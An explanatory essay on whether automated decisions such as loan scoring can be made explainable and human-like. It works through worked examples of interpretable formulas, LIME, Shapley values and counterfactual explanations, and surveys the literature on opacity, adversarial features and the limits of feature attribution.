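# The feasibility of making algorithmic decision-making human-like and explainable

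## What would it mean for an automated decision to be explainable or human-like?

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person or case, or produces a score on which the decision is based. Banks use such systems to grant or refuse loans. Hospitals, employers, benefit offices and courts use them to rank or assess patients, job applicants, claimants and defendants. The decision subject is the person the system decides about. Many of these systems reach decisions in a way that nobody can follow, and researchers have proposed two remedies. One is to make the decisions explainable, so that people can find out how the system reached them. The other is to make the system human-like, so that it reaches its decisions by roughly the steps a person would take. A system can have either property without the other, although people often talk as if they were the same.

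### Written rules and learned rules

The oldest way to automate a decision is to write the rule down. A programmer at a bank might write a rule that refuses any applicant whose debts exceed 40 percent of their yearly income. Somebody chose that rule and may be able to explain why. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) describes how a machine learning algorithm instead searches a large set of examples for relationships that might serve as a reliable basis for decisions. Nobody writes the resulting rule, and it may contain relationships that nobody had thought of, which is much of the method's appeal.

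A hypothetical loan applicant earns $40,000 a year and owes $20,000. The bank knows two things about her, her income and her debt, each of which is called a feature in machine learning. Under the written rule, the bank refuses her because her debts are 50 percent of her income.

A second bank has no written rule. It has records of thousands of old loans, with each borrower's income, debt and repayment history, and its software tries out different weights for the two features until it finds the ones that best separate the loans people repaid from the loans they did not. Suppose the result, in thousands of dollars, is

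score = income − 2 × debt

and the bank lends to anyone who scores 10 or more. Our applicant scores 40 − (2 × 20) = 0, so this bank refuses her too. The verdict is the same but the rule is not, and the 2 in the formula has no author. It is there because of a pattern in the old records.

*Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2018) traces the wish for explanations to expert systems, early AI programs that applied explicit if-then rules. Machine learning then produced models that were far more accurate but much harder to understand. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) dates explainable AI as a formal research field to a 2016 programme of DARPA, the American military's research agency. The European Union adopted its data protection regulation in the same year, and explanation also became a matter of legal compliance.

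### What makes a system opaque

An opaque system, or black box, is one in which people cannot follow how inputs lead to outputs, because the process is either secret or too complex. Secrecy is the simpler problem. A lender may hide the fact that it scores people, or it may admit this but hide the method, to protect a trade secret or to prevent applicants from gaming it. Disclosure would solve this problem, at least for readers trained to understand source code. Secrecy is not unique to algorithms, as Selbst and Barocas point out, since a committee of loan officers can also hide its criteria.

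Complexity survives disclosure. Selbst and Barocas call a model inscrutable when its rules are "so complex, numerous, and interdependent that they defy practical inspection". Their test is whether a person can run the model in their head, putting in some values and working out what will come out. They list four mathematical properties that bear on this, and the second bank's formula does well on all of them:

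- It is linear: each extra thousand dollars of debt costs two points, whether it is the first thousand or the fiftieth.
- It is monotonic: more debt never raises the score.
- It is continuous: a small change in income never makes the score leap (the decision does leap, at 10).
- It has only two dimensions, so one could draw the whole thing on a sheet of paper.

Real scoring systems have done much worse, even before machine learning. Selbst and Barocas quote one that Winnie Taylor described in a law review in 1980. It gave applicants 39 points if they had lived at their address for less than six months, 30 for six months to about a year and a half, and 27 for about a year and a half to nearly three and a half years. An applicant could not get back to 39 until she had stayed for seven and a half years. Anyone can look up a score in that table, but nobody could run a model in their head if it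 had a few dozen such features, each altering the effect of the others.

Whether a model is opaque also depends on who is trying to understand it. Afroogh and colleagues include this in their definition of a black box, under which the same model can be clear to its developers but incomprehensible to a domain expert or an ordinary user.

### Readable but strange

Suppose the second bank dropped debt from its formula and instead gave points to applicants who use a web browser they installed themselves. The arithmetic would be even easier, but it would be unclear what a browser has to do with repaying a loan.

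Selbst and Barocas call such a model nonintuitive because people can see exactly which relationship the decision rests on but cannot give a sensible explanation of why it holds. The browser example comes from a real study, cited by the legal scholar Pauline Kim, in which employees who had installed a browser that did not come with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. An analytics officer at the company involved suggested that such people make active, informed choices. The officer may be right, but Kim allows that the link could equally be a coincidence, and the model provides no way to tell.

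The same article gives a medical example that is easier to resolve. Rich Caruana and colleagues examined a model for predicting complications from pneumonia and found that it associated asthma with a *lower* risk of death. The records did contain this pattern, because patients with asthma watch their breathing and so came to hospital earlier, and staff treated them faster because they considered them high-risk. A hospital that used the model to decide who could safely go home would have withdrawn the care that produced these good results. Doctors could catch the problem because the model was open to inspection.

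But they could catch it only because everyone knows that asthma is bad for the lungs. Selbst and Barocas ask what a doctor should make of a model that had picked out skin cancer instead. The pattern might be an accident of the data or a discovery, and the doctor could not tell which by medical intuition. This kind of case seems more important to me, if only because people value machine learning for finding patterns they would not have guessed.

 

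Restricting a model to causes, as critics of "mere correlation" sometimes propose, would not remove the difficulty either, because the causes of human behaviour can be as odd as the correlations.

People need a description of an inscrutable model that they can understand. With a nonintuitive model, they already have that description but don't know why the rule is what it is or whether it is a good one. The second question is about justification, meaning the normative reasons that count in favour of a decision, whatever process produced it. These differ from motivating reasons, which are what actually moved the decider. In the loan case, the bank's motivating reason for refusing the applicant was her score of 0. If she would probably default, that is a normative reason to refuse her.

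### Explanation and faithfulness

Afroogh and colleagues complain that researchers sometimes use "explainable" and "interpretable" interchangeably and sometimes contrast them, and they offer their own glossary as provisional. Here an interpretable model is one simple enough that a person can follow how it reaches its output. The second bank's formula is interpretable, so it serves as its own explanation. For an opaque system, a separate method can explain the output afterwards, which is called a post hoc explanation.

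Explanations also differ in how much they cover. Selbst and Barocas distinguish explaining a single outcome from explaining the logic behind all outcomes. If the bank gives the applicant its formula and threshold, she has the logic. If it explains only her refusal, it might use a feature attribution, which states how much her income and debt each contributed, or a counterfactual explanation, which states what change would have led to approval. In her case, either an income of $50,000 or debts of $15,000 would have been enough.

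Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the system actually did. An explanation can fit a decision perfectly and still be unfaithful. Sheh and Monteath compare this to drawing curves through a single point, since infinitely many curves pass through it. Suppose the second bank tells the applicant that it refused her because her debts exceed 40 percent of her income. Her debts do exceed 40 percent, so the explanation fits the decision. She pays off $4,000, which brings her to exactly 40 percent, and applies again. The bank refuses her a second time because it decides by her score, which is now 40 − (2 × 16) = 8, and not by the 40 percent rule, which the other bank uses.

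Sheh and Monteath call this kind of account a post hoc rationalisation, as opposed to an "introspective" explanation, which comes from the decision process itself. They warn that the recipient may be unable to tell which one she has. An explanation also needs more than faithfulness to the decision process to be useful. An engineer could print every number inside a neural network, a model that passes its inputs through layers of simple calculations, and the printout would be entirely true but would help nobody.

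### Reasoning as a person does

Human-like reasoning, which some researchers call cognitive alignment, means reaching the same decisions as a person through similar steps and considerations. Psychologists similarly distinguish as-if models, which reproduce only people's choices, from process models, which also reproduce the steps by which people choose.

*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with people who had to decide which of two patients should receive a kidney. Some interviewees cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Some counted the features in favour of each patient and chose the one with more. A weighted sum of the patients' features might predict many of these choices, but it would include neither the cut-off nor the counting, so it would be an as-if model at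 best.

It is less clear how close the resemblance has to be, and to whom. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want AI that reasons as its users would with enough time and information, which is already an idealised version of the user. They acknowledge that "how I think" can be described at many levels, from neural activity to values, and suggest aiming at the level of the considerations people consciously weigh. That is a sensible place to start, since people could recognise reasoning at that level as their own.

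Their definition combines the two goals by requiring the system to convey its reasoning faithfully. Their survey partly separates them. It described three imaginary systems to 150 American participants and asked them to assume that all three were equally accurate. The first cannot accurately report how it reached its output. The second reports accurately but reasons in a way that can feel foreign. The third reports accurately and reasons as a thoughtful, informed person would. A statistically significant majority preferred the third system in 5 of 16 domains, including bail decisions and medical allocation. The survey did not include a system that judges like a person but cannot report how, though such systems exist. The table gives a real example of each of the four types.

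| | People can follow how it works | People cannot follow how it works |
|---|---|---|
| **Judges much as people do** | The kidney model of Cousins and colleagues, which applies a simple rule to each feature and then combines the results | A neural network that learns to predict people's kidney choices |
| **Judges in a way foreign to people** | The credit scorecard with 39, 30 and 27 points for length of residence | An image classifier that separated wolves from huskies by the snow in the background |

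Each line of the scorecard is easy to read, yet it is hard to imagine a loan officer who trusts newcomers and eight-year tenants more than three-year tenants. Marco Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained the wolf classifier on photographs in which the wolves had snow behind them, to test whether people would notice the flaw. They used a post hoc method to show what the classifier relied on.

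The neural network for kidney choices has a weaker claim to its place in the table than the others. Cousins and colleagues grant that such a network may learn a person's cut-off rule, but it would represent the rule in a form that nobody can read. An observer can therefore check that its choices match people's choices, but not the steps behind them. Human-like reasoning in the strict sense thus remains unproven for any opaque system. People can read the weighted sum fitted to kidney choices, and it predicts human choices, but Keswani and colleagues note that its reasoning may still feel foreign to the people it models.

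### Who wants an explanation, and for what

*Explainable* always means explainable to somebody. *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) lists seven roles around a machine learning system, from the creators who build it to the examiners who audit it, and ties interpretability to the goals of each role. Four of these roles matter most for decisions about individuals.

Developers want explanations that help them find faults. Knowing that a classifier relied on snow in one photograph suggests which others it will get wrong. Sheh and Monteath add that a developer often needs to know how the training data produced the fault, which an explanation of a single output doesn't cover.

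The official who uses the system, such as a loan officer given a credit score, has to decide whether to follow it in each case. She needs some idea of where the system is likely to fail, given quickly and in the terms of her own work. Keswani and colleagues cite research in which physicians asked for explanations that refer to familiar evidence such as test results.

An auditor or regulator needs to know the true basis of the decisions across many cases. Sheh and Monteath argue that compliance work requires introspective explanations, whereas a merely plausible one may be enough for someone asking why a service robot took a longer route through a building. That is reasonable for such robots but would be a poor rule for lenders, because applicants may act on the explanation, as the one who paid off $4,000 did. The auditor also needs to know the system's logic and the pattern of its results,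 because an auditor can't tell from a single refusal whether a bank turns down one group more often than another.

The decision subject has the most varied needs. Selbst and Barocas find three reasons in the literature for giving people explanations: respect for their dignity and autonomy, practical help in getting a different result, and a basis for judging whether the decision rests on acceptable grounds. A counterfactual explanation serves the practical purpose well, because an applicant who knows that debts of $15,000 would have been low enough can plan. If she thinks the bank is wrong to count a dollar of debt twice as heavily as a dollar of income, she needs to see the formula and have someone at the bank who can defend it.

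## How do learned algorithms decide differently from people?

Critics who doubt that automated decisions can become human-like, or that anyone can explain them in human terms, tend to start from how differently algorithms and people decide. They point to several differences and seldom set them out as one argument. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. Learned algorithms optimise over many variables at once, whereas people reason with a few considerations that mean something to them.
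2. Algorithms owe some of their accuracy to patterns that people cannot perceive.
3. Decisions about people depend on qualitative facts, emotion, moral judgment and trade-offs between conflicting goals, and algorithms either drop these or cannot weigh them.
4. Algorithms follow rules consistently while people use discretion, and more of one means less of the other.
5. Nobody can make an algorithm human-like, or explain it in human terms, without removing these differences, and removing them would cost too much of what makes the algorithm useful.
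6. So it is impractical to humanise algorithms that decide about people.

Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, supply much of the material on qualitative facts and discretion, but they draw a weaker conclusion. They argue against two optimistic views: that machines should take over decisions about people because people decide so badly, and that people and machines will decide better together. They conclude that human and machine decision-making "are not readily compatible" and so are very hard to combine, but two processes can be hard to combine even if each is easy to explain. They also say that algorithms cannot yet handle the moral and emotional side of such decisions and "might never be able to", which is much weaker than saying they never will be.

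In *Against the Dehumanisation of Decision-Making*, Noto La Diega (2018) argues that algorithms cannot and should not replace human decision-makers. But a system that cannot replace a judge could still reason more like one than today's systems do. So none of these three works argues that the differences between algorithmic and human decision-making make human-like algorithms impractical.

### Optimisation over many variables

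The sociologist Jenna Burrell illustrated the mismatch in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) with two small programs, one of which is a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. A person explaining why a mark is a 9 would mention the loop and the tail. The network multiplies the brightness of each pixel by weights and passes the results through a middle layer of units. Training adjusts the weights until errors become rare. Nothing in this procedure requires the middle layer to detect loops or tails, and Burrell points out that the network does not split the task into such parts.

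Her other program is a spam filter that gives each word a weight and adds up the weights. A reader recognises the scam about a stranger with a fortune to move out of Nigeria by its story, but the filter only checks which words occur.

Optimisation alone can't be the obstacle, because it also produced the second bank's formula, which anyone can follow. Each weight in the spam filter is just as readable, but nobody would give a list of a thousand small weights as a reason for deleting an email. In the digit network, even the individual weights mean nothing to a reader. The premise about optimisation is therefore true of large models but not of learned algorithms in general.

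People can describe a decision process even when it differs from human reasoning. Kasirzadeh (2019), in *Mathematical Decisions & Non-causal Elements of Explainable AI*, argues this through the invented case of Nora, a job applicant rejected by a deep neural network. Kasirzadeh grants that people cannot comprehend the function the network learns. But when Nora asks why it rejected her, she could be asking at least five things: which of her features caused the rejection, which merely correlated with it, what the training procedure was optimising, how the training data contributed, and which facts about her the company had turned into numbers.

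Explanation methods mostly address the questions about causes and correlations, but the other questions have answers too, and some are easy to follow. Suppose the company finds staff turnover expensive and so defines a good employee as one who stays a long time. Nora can understand and dispute that choice without reading the algorithm's weights. Likewise, someone at the second bank decided that its formula should predict repayment.

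This weakens the claim that a foreign process can't be explained. But it doesn't make the process any more human-like, and Nora can't learn from the company's definition of a good employee why the network scored her below the person who got the job.

### Patterns people cannot perceive

Image classifiers supply the clearest evidence that algorithms use patterns people cannot see. A classifier can mislabel a photograph after a change too slight for anyone to notice, and photographs altered this way are called adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the classifiers were responding to real information, though most researchers had until then regarded adversarial examples as a malfunction.

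For them a feature is anything one can compute from an image *x*, such as how furry it looks. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature *f* is useful if on average it points to the right label:

E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is robust if this still holds after the most damaging small change δ that an adversary could make to the image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

To show that some features are useful but not robust, the researchers imperceptibly altered photographs from a standard ten-class set until an ordinary classifier assigned each one to a different class. They then relabelled each picture to match, so a picture of a dog that was now classified as a cat was labelled "cat". They trained a new classifier only on these pictures, which all look mislabelled to a person.

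The new classifier nevertheless got 63.3 percent of ordinary, unaltered test photographs right, compared with about 10 percent for guessing and 95.3 percent for normal training. In a harsher version, the new labels followed a fixed scheme, so that every dog was labeled a cat and every cat was labeled, say, a ship. The classifier still scored 43.7 percent. Visible features may account for a small part of the 63.3 percent, as Gabriel Goh showed, but they can't account for the 43.7 percent, because in the harsher version they pointed to the wrong answer.

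Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a model relies on such features, nobody should expect an explanation of it to be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. But they also reduced this reliance by filtering most of these features out of a training set. Ordinary training on the filtered pictures produced a classifier that was accurate and much harder to fool.

According to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), some non-robust features may be more interpretable than they seem, because they are small patterns that look meaningless alone but are entangled with patterns people recognise. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples exploit no real pattern, only flaws in one particular set of weights, a possibility Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020)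 asks whether people would use the invisible features in their own categories if they could recognise them. If they would, algorithms and people seem to differ more in what they can perceive than in how they reason.

In *AI Recognition of Patient Race in Medical Imaging* (2022), Judy Gichoya and colleagues trained neural networks to identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans, which radiologists cannot do. The networks succeeded even on badly degraded images, and the team could not establish what information the networks were using. A diagnostic model might therefore treat patients differently by race without doctors being able to detect it by looking at the scans.

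This difficulty affects decisions about loans and benefits less. An official can usually see every input, such as an income or a debt, but she cannot follow how the algorithm combines them.

### Same words, different concepts

Language models broadly group words as people do, putting furniture with furniture and birds with birds. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 40 models against data from psychology experiments of the 1970s, which cover 1,049 items in 34 categories and include ratings of how typical each item is. A language model represents a word as a long list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers grouped the items by the similarity of their embeddings and compared the groups with the human categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The models reached about 0.55 at their best layer.

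The models matched human judgements much less closely within categories. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. In a model that organised the concept the same way, the embedding of "bird" would be closer to that of "robin" than to that of "penguin". For most of the text-generating models, the correlation between this closeness and human typicality ratings was below 0.15, while BERT, an older and much smaller model, reached 0.38. Typicality could matter whenever a rule uses an ordinary word and it is unclear whether the word covers a case, as when an official has to decide whether two people who share a flat are a household.

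Shani and colleagues also scored each set of categories on how finely it divides the items and how widely the embeddings spread within each category, with lower scores being better. The models' groupings scored better than the human categories every time. The researchers infer that models tend towards statistical compression and that people keep less efficient categories because these help them reason flexibly. That inference seems shaky because the clustering method they used picks groups to keep the spread small, which gives the models' groupings an advantage over the human categories.

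The typicality result is more reliable, but it also has limits. The researchers needed access to embeddings, so they could not test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude. Closeness between embeddings may also be a poor guide to which bird a model would call more typical if asked.

### What the numbers leave out

Someone has to turn people into data before a system can score them, and Solove and Matsumi argue that this drops whatever is hard to count. A database records what people did but not why. Solove and Matsumi imagine a law school that programs an algorithm to look for applicants who will pass the bar exam and get a lucrative job. The algorithm may overlook applicants who would struggle with the exam but eventually pass, or who would use the degree to go into journalism or badly paid public interest work.

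Admissions also involve conflicting goals. The most consistent method might be to look only at test scores and grades, but a college also wants students with unusual experience, a balance of men and women, and a variety of interests. The ideal may therefore be a fairly consistent policy with "some swerves for special cases". Solove and Matsumi think machines are bad at this because they struggle when told to do inconsistent things.

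Choosing a class of students that is both strong on average and balanced is a standard optimisation problem, which software can solve once somebody has specified how much balance matters. Treating applicants differently is also consistent if they differ in some relevant way. But a scoring system fails when nobody thought to record the relevant difference.

Language models have weakened this part of the argument because they accept text. An admissions office can give one an applicant's whole essay, and a benefits office the whole case file, without first choosing which facts to record in a table. The model still converts the words into numbers, but the reason someone missed a year of school is no longer discarded beforehand. The model may not give that reason the weight an experienced admissions officer would. The typicality findings are some reason to doubt that it does, though rating birds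 is very different from judging an applicant's life.

Training an algorithm on more text doesn't help it with the moral part of a decision, which Solove and Matsumi illustrate with sentencing. An algorithm can estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, but it can't settle how much that likelihood should count towards the sentence, because that depends on what one thinks punishment is for. Even the estimate is hard to make, since reoffending depends partly on the sentence itself, for example on what happens to the defendant in prison and whether they train for a job there.

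A language model asked to sentence an offender would certainly produce a sentence, which would implicitly give some weight to the risk of reoffending. The output would not show that this weight is right or that anyone with authority had chosen it. A legislature could choose the weight and have programmers write it into the algorithm, which would then apply a human value judgment without having made one. This is a good reason to keep people in charge of such choices, but a weaker reason to think that the rest of the process cannot resemble human reasoning.

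Solove and Matsumi draw on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who holds that emotions involve an awareness of value. On this view, a judge's pity is partly a way of noticing that something matters. This counts less against making algorithms human-like if a system could take account of the same thing without feeling pity. The feeling may not be necessary if human-like reasoning means weighing similar considerations, as Keswani and colleagues propose. But if a defendant is owed the feeling itself, it is hard to see how redesigning the system could supply it.

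Dariusz Jemielniak makes a related argument that AI erodes the rationality of organisations. In *Rationality, Augmentation, and the Limits of Critique*, Przegalinska objects that he compares real algorithms with idealised people. She cites Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster as evidence that organisations ignored warnings and clung to outdated categories long before they had AI. She also argues that failures of particular systems do not prove his general thesis. For example, one healthcare algorithm used patients' costs as a proxy for their medical need, which was misleading because use of healthcare differed by race, and Przegalinska sees this as a reason to use a better proxy.

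Both points count against the idea that human judgment is superior, but Solove and Matsumi don't claim that it is. They accept that people often decide badly. They say that human and algorithmic decision-making are different in kind, and two processes can differ greatly even if both are poor.

### Rules and discretion

Officials who apply policy to individuals, such as judges, police officers and social workers, have long faced a dilemma. They should treat everyone alike by following set rules, but they should also respond to the circumstances of each case. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, explains that agencies adopt algorithms partly to curb the bias and arbitrariness that discretion allows. But an algorithm follows its predetermined rules even in cases nobody foresaw. Solove and Matsumi quote Green's point that algorithms offer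 consistency while people offer flexibility, and that policymakers who ask people to oversee algorithms often miss the "inherent tension" between the two.

Suppose $10,000 of our loan applicant's $20,000 debt is a hospital bill that her insurer has agreed to pay next month. A loan officer who hears this could count only the other $10,000, so that she scores 40 − (2 × 10) = 20 and gets the loan. The second bank's software has no input for this fact, so it refuses her. The bank could add a feature for debts that someone else will pay, but other applicants will have circumstances that the new feature doesn't cover.

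An officer who can choose whether to believe an applicant's story about the insurer may believe it only from people he likes. Solove and Matsumi reply that inconsistency can limit harm, because a prejudiced officer affects only his own applicants, while a biased algorithm affects everyone it scores.

Noto La Diega doubts that anyone can tell in advance which cases need discretion. His example is a broadly worded British law of 2016 that banned psychoactive substances. Parliament had rejected amendments to exempt poppers, a recreational drug, and some police forces treated them as banned. Then the government's advisory council on drugs explained that poppers affect the nervous system only indirectly, so the ban did not cover them. A program that matched the drug to the wording of the law might well have made the same mistake as those police forces.

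The tension Green describes is between following fixed rules and using discretion, and both people and machines can do either. A clerk with a fixed table of penalties has no more discretion than a formula. A language model that reads the applicant's letter about her insurer can take it into account even though no programmer planned for hospital bills. But it may also treat two similar letters differently because of their wording. Engineers can therefore give a machine more discretion, but it then loses some of the consistency that made algorithms attractive, much as people do when they use discretion. Green advises agencies to alter an algorithm that ignores essential criteria, and to stop using it only if they can't alter it.

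### Do the differences have to go?

The argument still depends on the claim that humanising an algorithm means removing these differences, and that doing so would sacrifice too much. Explaining an algorithm often does not require removing them, because someone can describe a process unlike human reasoning, as with Nora's employer and its preference for people who stay. To reason like a person, though, the algorithm has to stop using patterns and procedures that no person would use, and the question is how much accuracy it would lose.

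Ilyas and colleagues analyzed a simple case in which the two classes form overlapping clouds of points. In that case, training a classifier to withstand small changes to its input, called robust training, prevents it from learning the most accurate rule. But they also describe a similar arrangement in which robust training finds a classifier that is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, while ordinary training misses it. How much robust training reduces accuracy therefore depends on the data, and someone would have to measure it for each kind of decision.

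Robustness is only one part of being human-like. A robust loan model could still count debts in a way no loan officer would. Ilyas and colleagues recommend building human assumptions into training to make models both robust and interpretable. Cousins and colleagues did something similar for kidney allocation by starting from the rules people reported using.

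## Can an opaque system be explained after it has decided?

A bank that doesn't want to replace its opaque model can keep it and use post hoc explanations. Three especially common kinds are simple formulas that approximate the model near one case, Shapley values and counterfactual explanations. The bank can produce all three without looking inside the model, by feeding it altered cases and recording the outputs.

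Suppose a third bank uses an opaque model to turn income and debt into an approval probability, and lends to anyone who gets 0.50 or more. Our applicant, who earns $40,000 and owes $20,000, gets 0.10.

### A simple formula near the case

LIME is short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it on the idea that a model may be too complicated to summarise as a whole and still behave simply around one applicant. To explain the refusal, the bank would:

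1. make up several thousand applicants by altering our applicant's income and debt;
2. run the opaque model on each of them and record the output;
3. give each made-up applicant a weight, which is larger the closer they are to the real one;
4. fit a linear formula to the recorded outputs, so that errors on heavily weighted applicants count most.

If *x* is the real applicant, *z* a made-up one and D the distance between them, the weight is

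weight(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where σ sets how quickly the weight fades with distance. If *f* is the opaque model, the fourth step looks for the formula *g* that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ weight(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²

Ribeiro and colleagues also limit the number of features in the formula, because nobody could take in hundreds of them. For text and photographs, their version deletes words or greys out patches instead of altering numbers.

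Suppose the method gives the third bank this formula, in thousands of dollars:

probability ≈ 0.10 + 0.02 × (income − 40) − 0.03 × (debt − 20)

For applicants similar to ours, an extra thousand dollars of income adds about two percentage points, and paying off a thousand dollars of debt adds about three. At an income of $50,000, the formula and the opaque model both give 0.30. At $80,000, the formula gives 0.90 but the model gives only 0.50, because each extra dollar adds less to the model's result as income rises.

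Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear formula if the model bends sharply even close to the case. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits the made-up cases and showing users the result. Our applicant would then see if the formula fit badly near her, but not how well it fit at $80,000, where the made-up applicants carry almost no weight.

### Shares of the blame

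Shapley values come from game theory, where the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1951 to divide a group's winnings among players who had contributed unequally. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted the idea to machine learning in a method called SHAP, which treats the features as the players and the model's output as the winnings.

The calculation compares our applicant with a reference applicant. Suppose the bank picks someone who earns $50,000, owes $5,000 and has an approval probability of 0.60. The bank replaces the reference applicant's income and debt with our applicant's, first one at a time and then both together. The first column of numbers in the table shows the results.

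| Figures taken from our applicant | First reference (earns $50,000, owes $5,000) | Second reference (earns $80,000, owes $17,000) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Income only | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Debt only | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **Income's share** | **−0.15** | **−0.40** |
| **Debt's share** | **−0.35** | **−0.10** |

With the first reference, our applicant's income lowers the probability by 0.10 if it goes in first (from 0.60 to 0.50) and by 0.20 if it goes in after her debt (from 0.30 to 0.10). The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders, here −0.15. Her debt lowers the probability by 0.30 or 0.40, so its share is −0.35. The general formula for feature *j* among *p* features is

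φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, where |S| is the number of features in S and v(S) is the model's output when only those features come from the applicant. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S are added before *j*. Seven features make 128 sets and twenty make more than a million, so software usually uses a sample.

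Based on these figures, the bank could tell our applicant that it refused her mainly because of her debt. But it could just as well have chosen the second reference applicant, who also gets 0.60. Income's share would then be −0.40 and debt's −0.10, so her income would become the main reason, even though neither the model nor the applicant has changed.

Both calculations are correct. The first reference applicant earns slightly more than ours and owes far less, while the second earns twice as much and owes nearly the same. Each set of shares explains why our applicant did worse than a particular person, and the bank would have to say which person. SHAP usually averages over the people in the training data, so the bank doesn't have to pick one person, but it still has to decide which people to include.

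The shares also mislead anyone who reads them as the gain from fixing a problem. The table shows that our applicant would score 0.50 and get the loan if she owed $5,000. Removing debt's share of −0.35 under the first reference would bring her only to 0.45, which is still a refusal. The share is smaller than the actual gain because it averages in the order in which debt is added first and lowers her score less.

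### A change that would reverse the decision

A counterfactual explanation addresses that practical question directly. Sandra Wachter and colleagues brought the idea into explainable AI in 2017. State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026), in *REASONX*, set out their method as a search for an altered applicant *x′* that keeps this quantity small:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here *y′* is the output the applicant wants, in our case 0.50. The first term penalises missing *y′*, and the second penalises moving far from the applicant's real figures. The software raises λ until the penalty for missing *y′* is large enough to rule out a miss, leaving the smallest change that produces *y′*.

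If we use the first reference applicant's figures as targets, reducing our applicant's debt to $5,000 is enough by itself to reverse the refusal. Raising her income to $50,000 is not, because that only brings her to 0.30. But if we use the second reference applicant's figures, raising her income to $80,000 would also bring her to 0.50. The refusal therefore has at least two true counterfactual explanations, one about debt and one about income.

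The smallest change that would have reversed a decision depends on how the software measures size. In dollars, paying off $15,000 of debt is a smaller change than earning $40,000 more. A common alternative is to divide each change by how much that feature typically varies between people. If incomes typically vary by $20,000 and debts by $5,000, the extra income counts as two and the repayment as three, so the software would report the extra income. Developers can also rule out impossible changes, such as becoming younger, or have the software return several options.

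The bank can check the claim in whichever option it sends by running the model on the altered figures. This is an advantage over LIME's formula and the Shapley shares, though the check is valid only until the bank retrains the model.

### Explanation or rationalisation?

In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, Babic and Cohen (2023) argue that LIME, SHAP and similar methods rationalise a decision after the fact without revealing how the system reached it. LIME's formula is a second model that imitates the original. If the imitation were perfect, the bank could use the second model to make its decisions and would have no black box to explain. Afroogh and colleagues make the same point in their definition of explainable AI, which describes the second model as either unfaithful to the original or not known to be faithful.

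Babic and Cohen illustrate the problem with a fictitious law school that admits students on their college grades and their score on the LSAT, an admission test. A small neural network sorts 150 invented students into admissible and inadmissible and makes six mistakes, compared with nine for a linear formula. The network separates the two groups with a curve. If the school explains the network with a straight line that fits the curve well near an LSAT score of 165, an applicant who scored 175 will think she needs a grade average of about 3.0, when the network requires at least 3.4.

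Babic and Cohen recognise that LIME would draw a new line for that applicant, but they think this makes matters worse. The school would then give different applicants different rules, and the rule it gave one applicant could predict the wrong decision for another. Applicants who compared letters would conclude that the school had been insincere with at least one of them.

This criticism seems fair if the school presents each line as its admission rule. But a curve has a different slope at each point, and the school can sincerely tell an applicant the slope at hers if it makes clear that it is telling her only that. The applicant with 175 would then have a true account of how a slightly better score or grade would affect her chances, though much less than the full rule.

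Babic and Cohen also compare the methods to a court clerk. A defendant asks why the judge refused him parole. The clerk looks through that morning's decisions, notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high school equivalency diploma in prison, and gives the lack of a diploma as the reason. If everyone who got parole had been wearing a blue T-shirt, that would have fit the decisions equally well. The clerk has found a pattern in the decisions, but he does not know what motivated the judge.

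The comparison leaves out one advantage of LIME. The clerk can only look at the judge's past decisions, whereas LIME can run the model on thousands of new cases. If the clerk could ask the judge to decide the same case again with the defendant in a different shirt, he would soon learn that shirts made no difference.

Some versions of SHAP replace an omitted feature with values typical of people who share the applicant's other features. They can therefore assign importance to a feature that the model ignores if it is correlated with one the model uses. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites two studies in which this approach assigned high importance to completely irrelevant features.

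### What the shares cannot reveal

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a broader result about feature attribution, which covers every method with two properties. The first is completeness, which means that the shares add up to the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its average output for the reference cases:

Σ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

Our applicant's shares have the first property, since −0.15 − 0.35 = 0.10 − 0.60. The second property is linearity. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's share must depend only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the model's slopes along a straight path from a reference case to the real one.

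Suppose our applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower her approval probability, and all she has is the shares. Any rule she uses to read an answer off them has two success rates, one for models where the answer is "raise" and one for models where it is "lower". Statisticians call these rates sensitivity and specificity. Bilodeau and colleagues take the lowest rate that the rule achieves on any model of each kind, and prove that

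specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

She could do equally well by tossing a coin, which has a rate of 0.5 for both.

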